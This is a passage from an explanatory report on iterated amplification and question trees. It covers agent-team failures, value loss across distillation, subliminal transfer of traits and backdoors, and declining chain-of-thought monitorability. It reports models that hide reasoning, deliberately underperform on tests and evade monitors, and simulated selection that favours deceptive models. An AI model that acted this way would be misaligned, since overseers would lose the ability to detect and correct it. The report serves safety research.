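Combining an agent in charge with the document was the most reliable remedy. It made the sepsis teams slightly more cautious than a single agent and closed about two-thirds of the gap on the news task. The agent in charge could change any file and made sure that somebody tested the whole program. The document didn't lead to more testing, but it seems to have made each agent more cautious in its own part of the work.

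Making one agent responsible worked better than making everyone responsible, as the experiments on bystanders would suggest. On the consulting tasks, where Srinivasan and colleagues found a clear gap with Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead also made the teams' proposals more ethical than a single agent's.

### Agents that serve different people

Teams can also do badly because each agent sees only one person's needs. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator that served everybody with a team in which each user had their own agent, in 77 scenarios where people had to share something, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar.

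The table gives results for two Claude models when the agents could send each other messages. For the computing budget and the software release, it shows the percentage of the best achievable value. For the clinic, it shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

| What people shared | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
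| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the team did.

Larger teams did less work, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% when the number of agents sharing the computing budget rose from four to sixteen. No agent took responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most. Adding a lead agent instructed to rank jobs by value fixed this for teams of four and eight, but not for teams of sixteen. With a lead agent, the teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator.

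The clinic scenarios most resemble a question tree, because the facts about a patient sometimes arrived in separate calls, for example from different relatives. Sonnet 5 teams often failed these patients because no agent had all the facts. But in 80% of the cases where an Opus 5 team failed such a patient, some agent had all the facts about the patient's urgency by the end. Opus 5 agents often booked a later day to avoid moving somebody's routine appointment.

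That is a value judgement about whom to inconvenience, and better instructions changed it. When Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers and to book before ending the call, the success rate of Opus 5 teams rose from 71% to 95%. The coordinator, which had only the ordinary instructions, succeeded 84% of the time. So part of the team's poor performance came from how its agents set priorities, and passing on more facts wouldn't have fixed that part.

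Passing on facts did matter for the group meals and trips. Other agents nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often ordered before reading the message. Letting only one lead agent place orders barely helped. When the researchers blocked orders until the agent had read its messages, 73% of the Opus 5 runs that had failed succeeded on a second try, compared with 46% of those rerun without the block. In the clinic, though, Opus 5 teams did better when their agents couldn't message each other and had to rely on the shared calendar and patient notes.

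### How these teams differ from a question tree

These teams aren't question trees, and the budget conflicts in *Worse Together* are weak evidence about HCH because each agent there represents somebody different, while copies of Hugh all want the same thing for the asker. The clinic results are more relevant, because all the agents there worked with the same patient notes and many of their failures didn't involve rivalry.

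The software teams are closer to HCH, because their members are copies with a shared goal. But their manager handed out modules and didn't have to write the final program. In a question tree, whoever asks the subquestions must also write the answer, so somebody is responsible at every level. This should reduce the neglect that Srinivasan and colleagues found. However, the most useful agent in their study could test the whole program and change any part of it. The top participant in the eye surgery tree can't do this, because they see only three replies and can't try out the operation.

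The software teams also had only two levels. A single agent could do their tasks alone, so the researchers could compare its work with the team's. Iterated amplification is meant for questions that no single copy can answer, so that comparison isn't possible. A deep tree also has more points at which responsibility can be lost.

The agents' obedience may be the most important similarity. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that staying within an assigned task is often sensible, because an agent that does whatever it thinks best can cause harm. Scott Garrabrant wanted HCH participants to behave this way and solve the chemistry problem in front of them. That rule would stop a false scare about eye clinics from spreading up the tree. But a programmer who follows it will finish a module without mentioning that the whole program sends patients home to die. A useful rule would have to let a real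 warning through, and the copy that receives it would have to distinguish it from a false one.

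## Whether a trained copy keeps the values of what it copies

The agents in those software teams were perfect copies of one another, but in iterated amplification each round's model only approximates the answers it learns from. Even if an ideal tree of Hughs would keep Hugh's values, the system developers build could lose them in distillation.

### Two kinds of imperfect copy

Yudkowsky doubted most of the method but found its use of imitation really interesting. An exact imitation of a decent person is as decent as that person, whereas a system that learns by trying to win the person's approval is not guaranteed to be.

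No trained model will copy a person exactly, so Yudkowsky asked how quickly the guarantee weakens as the imitation becomes less accurate. He thought this depended on how the copy differs from the original. If you know for certain that the copy behaves exactly like Christiano with an IQ five points lower, it will make more mistakes than he would, but it won't hide anything in its work that he wouldn't have hidden. But if you know only that people can't tell the copy from a human, you have no guarantee about anything people can't detect, which includes many of the most dangerous possibilities.

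Developers can measure how often a model's answers match Hugh's, or whether people can tell the two apart. These measurements provide the weaker kind of evidence. No test shows that a model differs from Hugh only in being slightly less intelligent.

### X-and-only-X

Yudkowsky calls the underlying difficulty the "X-and-only-X" problem. It is much harder to check that an AI designed a program to do X and nothing else than to check that the program does X. Suppose you ask an AI for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. You can easily test the program by running it on many cubes, and you can reward the AI for programs that need fewer moves. But the program might also switch the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that sends mobile phone signals. It would still solve the cubes, so a reward based on the solutions gives the AI no reason to leave the signals out.

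Question trees have the same problem. A copy of C could give the swimmer sensible advice in every test and still lean slightly towards one brand of goggles whenever it had a choice, without any single answer looking wrong.

Exact imitation would remove the problem, because if Hugh's program contains no transmitter, neither does his copy's. Yudkowsky argued, however, that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. Building a Go program whose play a scholar couldn't tell from the master Shusaku's would be harder than building one that beats him. People are cleverer than pocket calculators but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI that could imitate a person closely for a whole day would therefore probably be powerful enough to be dangerous, and developers would have to trust it before they used it to build trustworthy systems.

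Christiano had once suggested training a million different predictors, in the hope that at least one would predict people honestly, and then using real people to expose the others. Yudkowsky estimated the cost for a tree that sends a quadrillion (10¹⁵) messages, where tampering with a billion (10⁹) of them could corrupt the result. A dishonest predictor would have to move only about a millionth of its probability to harmful messages. So each time developers compare its predictions with what a person really wrote, its odds against an honest predictor fall by only a millionth. After n comparisons they have shrunk by a factor of

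(1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/1,000,000).

Seven million comparisons reduce the odds to about one in 1,100, and 14 million reduce them to about one in 1.2 million, which is roughly what you need when a million predictors might be dishonest. Each comparison takes a person a day, so 14 million would take about 38,000 years of work. Christiano thought better mathematics could probably reduce the number needed to a few comparisons per bad predictor, but he had become pessimistic about large collections of predictors anyway.

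Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply to several arguments that imitating people could lead to human extinction, including arguments by Yudkowsky and Christiano. They point out that very few people would accept human extinction even if they had total control over humanity. A model that did so would be an extremely poor imitation of anyone, while advanced models will probably imitate people well. This is a good reason not to expect extinction from a model that copies one person. It applies much less to smaller losses, such as a model caring a little less about the swimmer's right to say no, or to a model that copies other copies.

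### A stronger overseer who can look inside

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would solve the X-and-only-X problem, but he thought such imitation was implausible and didn't rely on it. He expected imperfect copies to "mess up all over the place", and wanted to arrange things so that a copy could be a lot less clever without turning against anyone. In *Against mimicry*, he concludes that building an AI that simply does what its user would do is a more sensible idea than it first appears, but seriously flawed.

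His alternative has two parts. One is informed oversight, in which an overseer smarter than the model also sees how the model reached its answer. Amplification is supposed to supply this overseer, which is H working with many copies of the model.

*Informed oversight* gives an example in which an overseer can't judge a model's output just by being smarter than the model. Suppose a function turns short codes into long strings of ones and zeros, and nobody can work out the code from the string. You want the model to produce a truly random string, not one made from a code beginning with 111. The two kinds look equally random, so the overseer, however clever, can't tell which it has received unless it can see how the model produced the string.

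Christiano suggested that the model could share its weights with a second model that explains what the first is doing. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) tries something similar, using one model as both an assistant and an observer. The researchers train the observer to predict the assistant's behaviour and answer questions about its hidden traits. Because the two roles share weights, training the observer also changes the assistant. The researchers therefore had to keep training the assistant to behave as it originally did, or the observer might have learned to describe the assistant as it was before the training changed it.

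The other part of Christiano's plan is training against worst cases. An adversary can search for inputs that make the model fail badly, or researchers can try to prove that no such inputs exist or look inside the model for signs of trouble. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) used the first approach on a filter meant to block stories in which someone is injured. People used a software tool to help them find failures for the researchers to eliminate.

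Christiano illustrates the weakness of such searches with an example. If finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, an adversary that searches for a year will find about 24 failures, and a thousand times as much real-world use will reveal about ten more. He hoped to make the search easier by looking only for malign failures, in which the model uses its intelligence to do something actively bad. He argued that a part of a model can become intelligent only if training exercises it, so the parts responsible for a malign failure must already be doing something during training, where an overseer could notice them.

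### Checking the model during distillation

Hubinger describes two ways to add such an overseer to the training loop. In both, H works with the current model to inspect it for deception and other dangerous behaviour.

In his version with intermittent oversight, they do this whenever there is a new model to imitate. The overseer is then at least as capable as any model the new one learned to imitate. But the new model might find a more efficient way to do the same work and become stronger than those models. Even a stronger overseer may miss a model's deception, because deception could be easier to hide than to find. Developers would therefore have to catch deception as soon as it appears.

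Hubinger suggests that it may be easier to check for a property that rules out deception, such as myopia. A *myopic* model chooses its answer only by how close it is to what HCH would say, and doesn't consider what the answer will lead to. It has no reason to deceive anyone now in order to get its way later.

In his other version, called relaxed adversarial training, the overseer estimates how likely the model is to do something catastrophic, and training lowers that estimate while improving the imitation. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* explains that the method is meant to prevent models that perform well in training but behave unacceptably on some input after release.

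Christiano warned that if developers look inside a model and train away every problem they can see, then after many rounds they may have removed the failures they understand and left only the ones they don't. This warning applies directly to this version. He thought that developers who were at all unsure of their methods should treat a glimpse of a possible catastrophe as a near miss and seriously rework the project. Intermittent oversight fits this advice better, because developers can stop the project over what the overseer finds without also teaching the model what to hide.

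### Selection over many rounds

In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, Stuart Armstrong says he has "no real objections" to distillation itself. He thinks it may introduce small errors, and that experiments will show whether it works. He worries more about what happens when people choose among the results round after round.

Suppose H asks several copies for a plan and stops at the first one H likes. Distillation will then favour whatever produces acceptable plans fastest, and Armstrong expects the models to become extremely good at manipulating H within a few rounds. If H looks for corrupted models and rejects them, the process favours models that look innocent. He suspects that a corrupted model might find it easier to appear perfectly good than an honest one would. He compares the whole series to a random walk, because each round only has to pass an imperfect test and nothing steers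 the models towards a good outcome.

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) simulates generations of models that must pass alignment tests. In most cases, the population ended up deceptive, with high test scores but low true value. Only combining better evaluators with tests that adapted to the models protected well against this without a large loss of performance. The simulation shows how selection could favor deceptive models, but not how often this would happen in real training.

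Armstrong later discussed with Christiano what each round has to preserve. He pointed out that good behaviour may last only while a model lacks the power to do harm. Christiano confirmed that he meant an aligned model must also judge its successor in a way that keeps the successor aligned, and that the successor must do the same for the next model.

Someone replying to Armstrong noted that small risks would still add up from round to round, as small mistakes do within a tree. If each round has a 99.9% chance of preserving this property, it has about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. Smaller steps could make each successor easier to judge, but developers would then need more rounds.

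### Training models on their own outputs

A few recent experiments follow a trait through many rounds of training. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, planted seven traits in language models, including misanthropy, sycophancy, superstitious optimism about luck and a mystical bliss. ("Idempotent" means that repeating a step changes nothing further.)

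The researchers planted each trait by training a model on AI-written examples of it. The model then answered requests for advice about things like work and health, and a new model trained on those answers. That model produced the training data for the next one, and so on for up to 20 rounds. Another model scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100. They counted a trait as growing if it rose at least 15 points above its planted level in the fourth round or later.

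| What each new model learned | Where its training started | What happened to the trait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To imitate the last model's answers | The original model | Usually faded or stayed level |
| To imitate documents by the last model | The original model | Grew in 12 of 270 runs |
| To prefer the last model's answers to the original model's | The last model | Often grew |
| To prefer the last model's answers to the original model's | The original model | Mostly didn't grow |

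Traits did not grow reliably when models learned by imitating answers. Optimism about luck grew when the researchers planted it with 24 examples and used 30 or 40 answers per round, but with 26 examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth round. They also took one run in which this trait had grown and repeated it ten times from the same planted model, changing only the random choices in later rounds, and the trait never grew in the same way again. Sycophancy grew as before in five of ten repeats, but in none when they planted it afresh. Growth in the document runs was somewhat easier to reproduce.

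When the trait grew, it also tended to ruin the model. By the end, one model's answers about luck consisted mostly of lucky emojis, which any overseer would notice. But when each model continued from the last one and learned to prefer that model's answers, the trait grew under a wide range of settings and the text often stayed fairly coherent, although the sentences got much shorter. Roe and colleagues consider this the most worrying case because companies may repeatedly update a model on feedback from users who like being agreed with.

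These results favour training by imitation over training by reward, and favour starting every round from the same original model. The 2018 experiment with the shuffles used imitation but kept training one model throughout.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

In Roe and colleagues' experiments, anyone could see the trait by reading the training data. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025 that a trait can also pass through seemingly unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, for instance, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers, then train a student model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often says "cat".

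This is a real case of the X-and-only-X problem. The student learned to continue lists of numbers, which was all that anyone checked, but it also picked up a preference for cats. *The Balloon Effect* (2026) reports that adjusting the numbers to remove a visible trace of the trait didn't detectably reduce how much of it the student picked up, although banning some features of the numbers altogether did. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student may acquire both the teacher's trait and a related one.

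Researchers disagree about when this happens. Nief and colleagues concluded that the effect was a side effect of LoRA, a training method that adds a small set of adjustable weights to a model and leaves the original weights unchanged. They found no effect when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before a conversation. One student model whose teacher favored wolves named them 50% of the time with the system prompt used in training and 13% without it. The untrained model named them 9% of the time.

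Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, showed that a model can pick up a hidden preference without LoRA. With about 26,000 lists of numbers, a model named cats 87% of the time after training with the smallest possible LoRA and 3% of the time after training on all its weights. With 500,000 lists, training all the weights also passed on the preference strongly. Repeating a small set of lists many times was much less effective than adding new ones. Developers therefore can't rely on full training to block hidden traits, especially if they use a lot of data.

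The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same base model, though Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different ones. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that telling a teacher to have a preference produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models, and failed for more complex ideas such as "AI is superior to humans". But Feng and colleagues cite later evidence that skills and backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger) can also transfer.

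Iterated amplification would normally use the same base model in every round, which is the most favourable condition for this kind of transfer. But Hugh is not a model and shares no weights with the student. Hidden signals in the training data could therefore pass on the assistants' quirks from round to round without passing on Hugh's values, which the student would have to learn from the content of the answers.

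### Ten generations of owls

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a hidden trait through ten generations of models. They trained a model to prefer owls, then had it write 30,000 lists of numbers. A fresh copy of the original model trained on the lists that passed a filter, then wrote the lists for the next generation.

The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers to questions about choosing an animal. The first model, trained on text about owls, mentioned them in every answer. The next generation did so in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth in 21.1%. The largest drop came when the training data changed to numbers, and the decline then slowed. The experiment can't show whether the trait would eventually disappear.

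The researchers also measured how far each model's internal activity had moved towards that of owl-loving models. The tenth generation still had about 58% of the first model's shift. When they removed the usual system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but the shift remained. Adding the internal changes from one of these models to the original model made it mention owls in about 19% of answers, even without the system prompt. An overseer who tested only behaviour, under the wrong prompt, would have missed the trait.

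These figures come from three chains, and the researchers chose two of them because many of the first model's lists had passed the filter. In another chain, almost none of the lists passed, and the preference died out. So the study shows that a hidden trait can last for ten generations, but not how often one would.

### What this means for a long chain

Fading is welcome when the trait is a planted vice, but it is a problem for Hugh's values, which people want to last. In the owl chains, each generation after the first kept on average about 90% of the previous generation's behaviour. If a habit of asking before acting faded at that rate, only about a third of it would be left after ten rounds. A fresh copy that lost the habit would presumably do what the original model tends to do.

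Iterated amplification has an advantage over these chains, because H takes part in every round and can put back some of what the last copy lost. As an invented illustration, let v be the strength of the habit in the current model, with 1 meaning as strong as in H. Suppose H restores a share c of what is missing when writing the group's answers, and distillation then keeps 90% of the result. The next model has

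v′ = 0.9 × (v + c(1 − v)).

The habit settles at about 82% of its original strength if H restores half of what is missing, and at about 47% if H restores a tenth, however many rounds follow. In this example, the share H restores matters more than the number of rounds, but H can restore only what H notices is missing. In a deep tree, H reads a few replies at the top and never sees most of the judgements beneath them.

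Distillation can also change some behaviours much more than others. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models distilled from a stronger reasoning model in a single round with ordinary models trained to follow instructions. The distilled models produced about as much toxic text on harmless prompts (20% against 18%) and leaked private information less often. But they stereotyped people substantially more, and refused only 8% of questions about events after their training data ended, although they should usually have said they didn't know.

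A copy may also match its teacher's answers without working in the same way. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) measured whether the problems that are hard for models are also hard for people. The correlation was 0.64 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, but 0.34 for models that had learned from it. This result isn't directly about values, but it counts against assuming that a model that learns Hugh's answers also learns how he reaches them.

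None of these experiments tests whether human values survive in a question tree. The chains passed on a single exaggerated trait that an AI wrote or a researcher chose, while a person's values conflict with each other and depend on the situation. Nobody split any questions, and no person helped write the answers between rounds. The teachers in the chains were no more capable than their students, whereas iterated amplification trains a model to give in one quick answer what a whole group worked out. A closer test would have people split real questions with a model's help, retrain the model for several rounds, and then check whether it still asks the swimmer before booking anything.

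## What splitting questions among people can still offer

Having people split the questions may give some protection even if nothing guarantees that a question tree keeps its participants' values. How much protection it gives depends partly on what you imagine a participant doing.

### Three pictures of the participant

William Saunders thought that one common picture of HCH gives people the wrong idea of why it might be safe. In that picture, the participants are workers like Bob, hired through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Bob sees one question of reasonable length, thinks for a short time, asks some subquestions and writes an answer. The case for safety rests entirely on Bob meaning well, thinking in human concepts and having to communicate in ordinary language that other people can read.

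Saunders also imagined a version without Bob. A safety team led by Alice writes 100 million questions that it believes capture all human reasoning. For each question, the team adds the subquestions to ask and simple code to combine the replies. Each "participant" is just a lookup in this table. The case for safety now depends on what Alice's team knows about AI safety, what it can prove about the system and how well the system works in practice.

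Bob returns in the third picture. Alice's team writes a manual on how to split questions safely. Bob studies it and applies its rules while the team checks his work. From many experiments with people like Bob, the team knows what sort of answers they give. It needs Bob only because the table is too big to write. At ten minutes an entry, 100 million entries would take about 8,300 working years. Similarly, nobody could list the German for every possible ten-word English sentence, but you can train a person to translate any of them.

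C might handle the question about the frequent swimmer quite differently in each version. The ordinary worker would use what he knows about swimmers and fear. With the table, C might respond to every question about operations by asking whether the person has agreed to one. Under the manual, C might have to leave any decision that is hard to undo to the asker but be free to judge the rest.

Saunders thought the ordinary workers might be safer than a computation without any people. But he would find it hard to trust them as the tree grew, because they might hand control to an unsafe process, deliberately or by accident. He thought the design work in the other two versions could prevent this, though he left open how much of it a safe system would need.

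A commenter objected that this gives up what had made some people optimistic. They had hoped the system would learn to reason in ways that people endorse, so that researchers wouldn't have to notice and solve every critical problem before building it. If participants only look up or apply what Alice's team has written, researchers would still have to notice and solve those problems in advance.

Saunders agreed "to some extent". A team using a table needs some way to find every mistake, which could take a lot of resources. People using a manual can correct some problems themselves, such as a typo in a question that the table couldn't handle, although participants in low-bandwidth oversight could notice only a few kinds of problem. The team could also add a thousand extra questions as sanity checks, whereas a compact formal theory of safe reasoning would have no such redundancy. He therefore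 thought the problem might be easier than finding such a theory, but still tricky.

Another commenter thought the table and the manual sounded a lot like old-fashioned AI, in which programmers write the rules of reasoning by hand. Saunders replied that human participation may add some safety but needs "a larger story" about why the whole computation is safe. He hoped HCH would make it easier to specify a safe set of rules, but admitted he couldn't argue for this rigorously.

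That is much less than the original promise, and Saunders's typo example is an easy one because anyone can see that "eye sugery" is a mistake. But if the manual gives too little weight to fear, a conscientious Bob will apply it as written.

### Messages that people can read

Participants in a tree influence each other only through what they write. If A1 exaggerates the risks of surgery, the exaggeration has to appear in A1's message to A, and a reviewer can compare that message with the ten Reddit posts. A reviewer can't check a judgement this way if it stays inside one person's head or one large model.

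But the messages have to exist, and in iterated amplification most of them disappear as the model learns to answer for whole branches of the tree. After ten rounds, the only messages left are those between H and the copies at the top. Developers can still ask a copy to split its question, but this shows how the copy might work out the answer, which may not be how it did.

They could also read the reasoning that many models write before they answer, known as a chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a promising but imperfect opportunity to catch an intention to misbehave, and one that might not last.

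The evidence at the end of 2025 was fairly encouraging. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 tests of whether a monitor model could tell what another model was doing. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the reasoning did substantially better than one that saw only actions and answers. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that none of the 13 models tested followed instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words, more than 15.4% of the time. This suggested that they would also struggle to hide a plan.

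By September this had changed, and monitors had become worse at catching misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests undetected, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. There may also be less to catch, because Astra seems to be better behaved, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks.

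In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in tests at the UK's AI Security Institute. Many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

One of these properties is that models need to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the tasks Astra can do half the time without writing any reasoning would probably take a human 15 to 40 minutes. The researchers had predicted that models might pass seven minutes by 2028. Each participant in Ought's setup has 15 minutes, so a model like Astra might do a participant's whole job without leaving any reasoning to read. That makes the messages between participants more valuable, because they are the only text the tree structure requires anyone to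 write.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that the decline will continue as models become more intelligent. Better initial training and some design changes let models reason more without writing their reasoning down. Training on text written by other models can also make them better at controlling what they write. This last effect is bad news for iterated amplification, because each model learns from answers that earlier models helped to produce.

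Training might reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its reasoning carries information about its answer. The researchers tested it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for example because earlier training had rewarded the model for fooling a monitor, and it helped in all three cases. The method uses no monitor, so it doesn't directly teach the model to satisfy one.

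Developers also have to avoid rewarding reasoning for looking good, even by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines one such accident at OpenAI. OpenAI concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have had substantial effects, and the reviewer thought OpenAI's investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

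Even honest reasoning helps only if the monitor can judge it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, asked a jury of three models to judge other models' analyses of security flaws in code. Although the jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and the correct answer, it marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. When the researchers made the jury demand evidence for every claim, it instead accepted almost nothing.

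In one case, a model claimed that stray null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text, would make a program reserve too little memory for a copy. This is wrong because the instructions that measure the text and those that copy it stop at the same null character. The jury unanimously accepted the analysis, but two human reviewers rejected it. People can't review millions of messages, so a large tree would need models to do most of the reading, and these results suggest that the models would miss many errors.

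### Reasoning that stays human

David Udell, who defended HCH in the essay discussed earlier, liked that the tree makes a serious effort, returns an answer and stops, as a large, competent group of people would, instead of pursuing a goal by any means. A program that searches for whatever scores highest doesn't work this way. Suppose the swimmer asks for the best way to see in the pool. People will mostly think of goggles, lenses and surgery, and they will rely on many unstated assumptions about which suggestions are reasonable.

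This protects the swimmer only while people, or very close copies of them, are doing the thinking. Udell points out that training fixes which answers the model should give but not how it gets them, and that the model almost certainly uses a different method from the person's. Training makes the two methods agree on familiar questions, but on a new question the unstated assumptions may be missing from the model's method. A big enough tree of real people can also depart from ordinary human reasoning if they start following rules whose purpose none of them understands.

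### Finding the step that went wrong

If the tree gives the swimmer bad advice, you can follow the messages down and may find that A left something off the list of factors, a list you wouldn't have if a single model had given the advice. You can then change how A's kind of question gets answered and keep everything else.

Finding the step that contains a mistake is hard. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) asked people to find the first mistake in physics solutions that models had written as numbered steps. In a pilot, two annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained a mistake, but only 43% of the time on which step it was in. They were within one step of each other 64% of the time.

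These solutions had definite right answers, and the annotators could read every step. The researchers asked only for the first false step, because they expected people to be less reliable at judging which mistake mattered most for the answer. But people repairing a tree have to make that judgment. For C's advice, they would also have to agree on what counts as a mistake. One reviewer might blame A for the list, another might blame C for taking the fear too lightly, and a third might say that nobody should have separated the two jobs.

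### Pieces that are easier to judge

Ought (2022) gives a better example of how splitting a question can help. Someone wants to know whether iron supplements would do them good. They clarify what they hope to gain, search for studies, and check whether each one was a randomised trial, whether its participants were similar to them, and whether its risk of bias is low enough. They discard the studies that fail and combine the rest. If none are left, they broaden the question and search again.

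Splitting can turn a question for an expert into smaller ones, some of which a careful amateur can answer. Most people couldn't judge a finished report on iron supplements, but many could check whether a particular study assigned its patients at random. It is harder for an amateur to decide how much bias to accept, or how to combine four studies that disagree. Even experts may differ on those judgements, which affect the conclusion most. So a tree of questions can make most of the work easy to check and still depend on a few steps about as hard as the original question.

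### A fast model of a slow procedure

People often know a method they would trust to answer a question, but it takes too much work to use every time. Ought suggests defining an ideal procedure for judging search results. For example, to decide whether a result is trustworthy, people might ask several questions, including whether its author is an expert in the field. No search engine could have people do this for every page, but developers could train a small network to answer each subquestion almost instantly.

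Training a separate network for each subquestion has an advantage over the loop in iterated amplification, because the answers to the subquestions remain visible. You can see, for example, that the system ranked a page highly because it judged the author to be an expert.

The fast model is only as good as the procedure and the training. Developers could check it by running the slow procedure on a random sample of questions. If 1% of the fast answers were bad, a sample of 300 would include at least one bad answer about 95% of the time. But a tree the size of Ought's example takes 2,500 hours of human work per question, so checking 300 answers would take about 375 working years. The developers would therefore have to use copies of the model for most of the check, and these might share its faults.

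### The alternative of rewarding approved answers

Ought gives two reasons for supervising the steps a model takes to reach an answer, rather than training it directly on whether people approve of its final answers. First, many important questions, such as what a policy will do over several decades, have no results to train on yet. Second, a model trained to get high ratings will eventually find ways to get them for answers that don't deserve them.

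A system that advises a business learns to choose whatever later turned out to be profitable if it is trained on results, whereas one trained on steps imitates decisions that looked good to a well-informed person beforehand. As a compromise, a person could shortlist several sensible decisions, and a model that predicts profits could choose among them. The model could still do harm, but only within limits that a person had approved.

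Of the 154 physics solutions with the right answer, 24 contained a mistake in the reasoning, and training on final answers would have rewarded all 24. Yeadon and colleagues found that seeing the right answer helped monitors catch mistakes much better when a solution's final answer was wrong, but they found no evidence that it helped when the final answer was right and the reasoning was faulty.

The researchers then told the monitors that a solution's wrong answer was correct. The monitors flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they saw the real answer, and 39 points less often than when they saw no answer. Monitors seem to be much less critical of an argument when they are told its conclusion is correct. If people are similar, showing reviewers the final recommendation before they check a tree's steps would remove much of the benefit of splitting the question up.

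Training on results usually works better by whatever measure you train on, as Ought accepts. You can always adjust all the parts of a system together to raise its final score, but even if the parts were meaningful before, they may no longer do what their names suggest. Something similar happened in image recognition and language processing, where researchers began with structured systems and then replaced them with networks that learned the whole task at once.

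A commenter on Ought's essay thought it plausible that people have limited time for supervision and should spend it on better describing the results they want. That seems right when good results are quick to recognise. For example, you can reward a program for winning at chess without having a theory of chess. For the swimmer, though, the advice is rated just after it is given, while its consequences last for decades, and describing the desired result better wouldn't let anyone see the actual result sooner.

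Iterated amplification doesn't belong clearly to either side of this comparison. The version trained by reward still rewards the model for winning the overseer's approval. The overseer's assistants make it harder to win approval dishonestly, but a dishonest answer that wins approval is rewarded all the same.

### Which questions are worth splitting

Splitting a question works best when people already understand which pieces of work it needs and how to combine them. Ought gives the example of the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and the plan for unfolding them, even though nobody had launched a telescope like it before. The table applies this idea to some of the questions in this report.

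| Question | Does it split well? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which trials of iron supplements studied people like me? | Yes | Someone can check each trial separately |
| What will glasses and surgery cost over ten years? | Yes | The parts are independent and add up |
| What will a vaccination policy do over thirty years? | Partly | There are no results to train on, but experts may dispute some steps |
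| Did the critic admire the film's politics or its art? | Badly | The evidence is spread through the whole review |
| Does the swimmer want permission to say no? | Badly | It depends on the tone of a whole conversation |

The last two questions most need an understanding of people, so a sensible system might split up the research but give the whole conversation to one participant, who would also write the final advice. This gives up the security of small inputs at only one point, where a person can pay attention.

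Splitting also takes time. Suppose each participant works for fifteen minutes and asks two subquestions. If they can ask both at once, a tree with ten levels below the top takes 165 minutes. If the second subquestion always depends on the answer to the first, as B's question depends on A's list, the same tree takes about 21 days. Copies of a model work much faster than people, but the ratio between the two times is the same.

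Answering subquestions separately also lowered a model's accuracy by about four percentage points. OpenAI describes a similar tradeoff for readable reasoning. A smaller model that reasons at length can come close to a larger one that reasons briefly and is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power. OpenAI calls the difference a monitorability tax. Developers might accept it for advice on an operation but not for advice on which goggles to buy.

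### A research assistant that helps design something better

Udell responded to many of these problems by arguing that the tree only has to serve as a research assistant. Researchers could use it to work on whatever remains of the alignment problem and then replace the tree with something better, so it would never need an account of what people ultimately value.

The commenter who gave the "42" example replied that even this assumes the participants will stick to the task. Udell had proposed a rulebook, and expected a model trained on people who follow it to follow it too. But eventually the model will face a case where the reasons for breaking a rule are stronger than any in its training. The training data doesn't determine what it should do then, and some models will follow the rule while others won't.

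The commenter also thought the reasons for leaving the task could appear very suddenly, just as the method reached its goal. While the assistant is summarising papers, H gains nothing by doing anything else. That changes when someone asks for the last piece of information they need to build a far more powerful system. The answer will change the world, whether in two minutes or two years, and participants who understand this have strong reason to consider what they want the world to be like.

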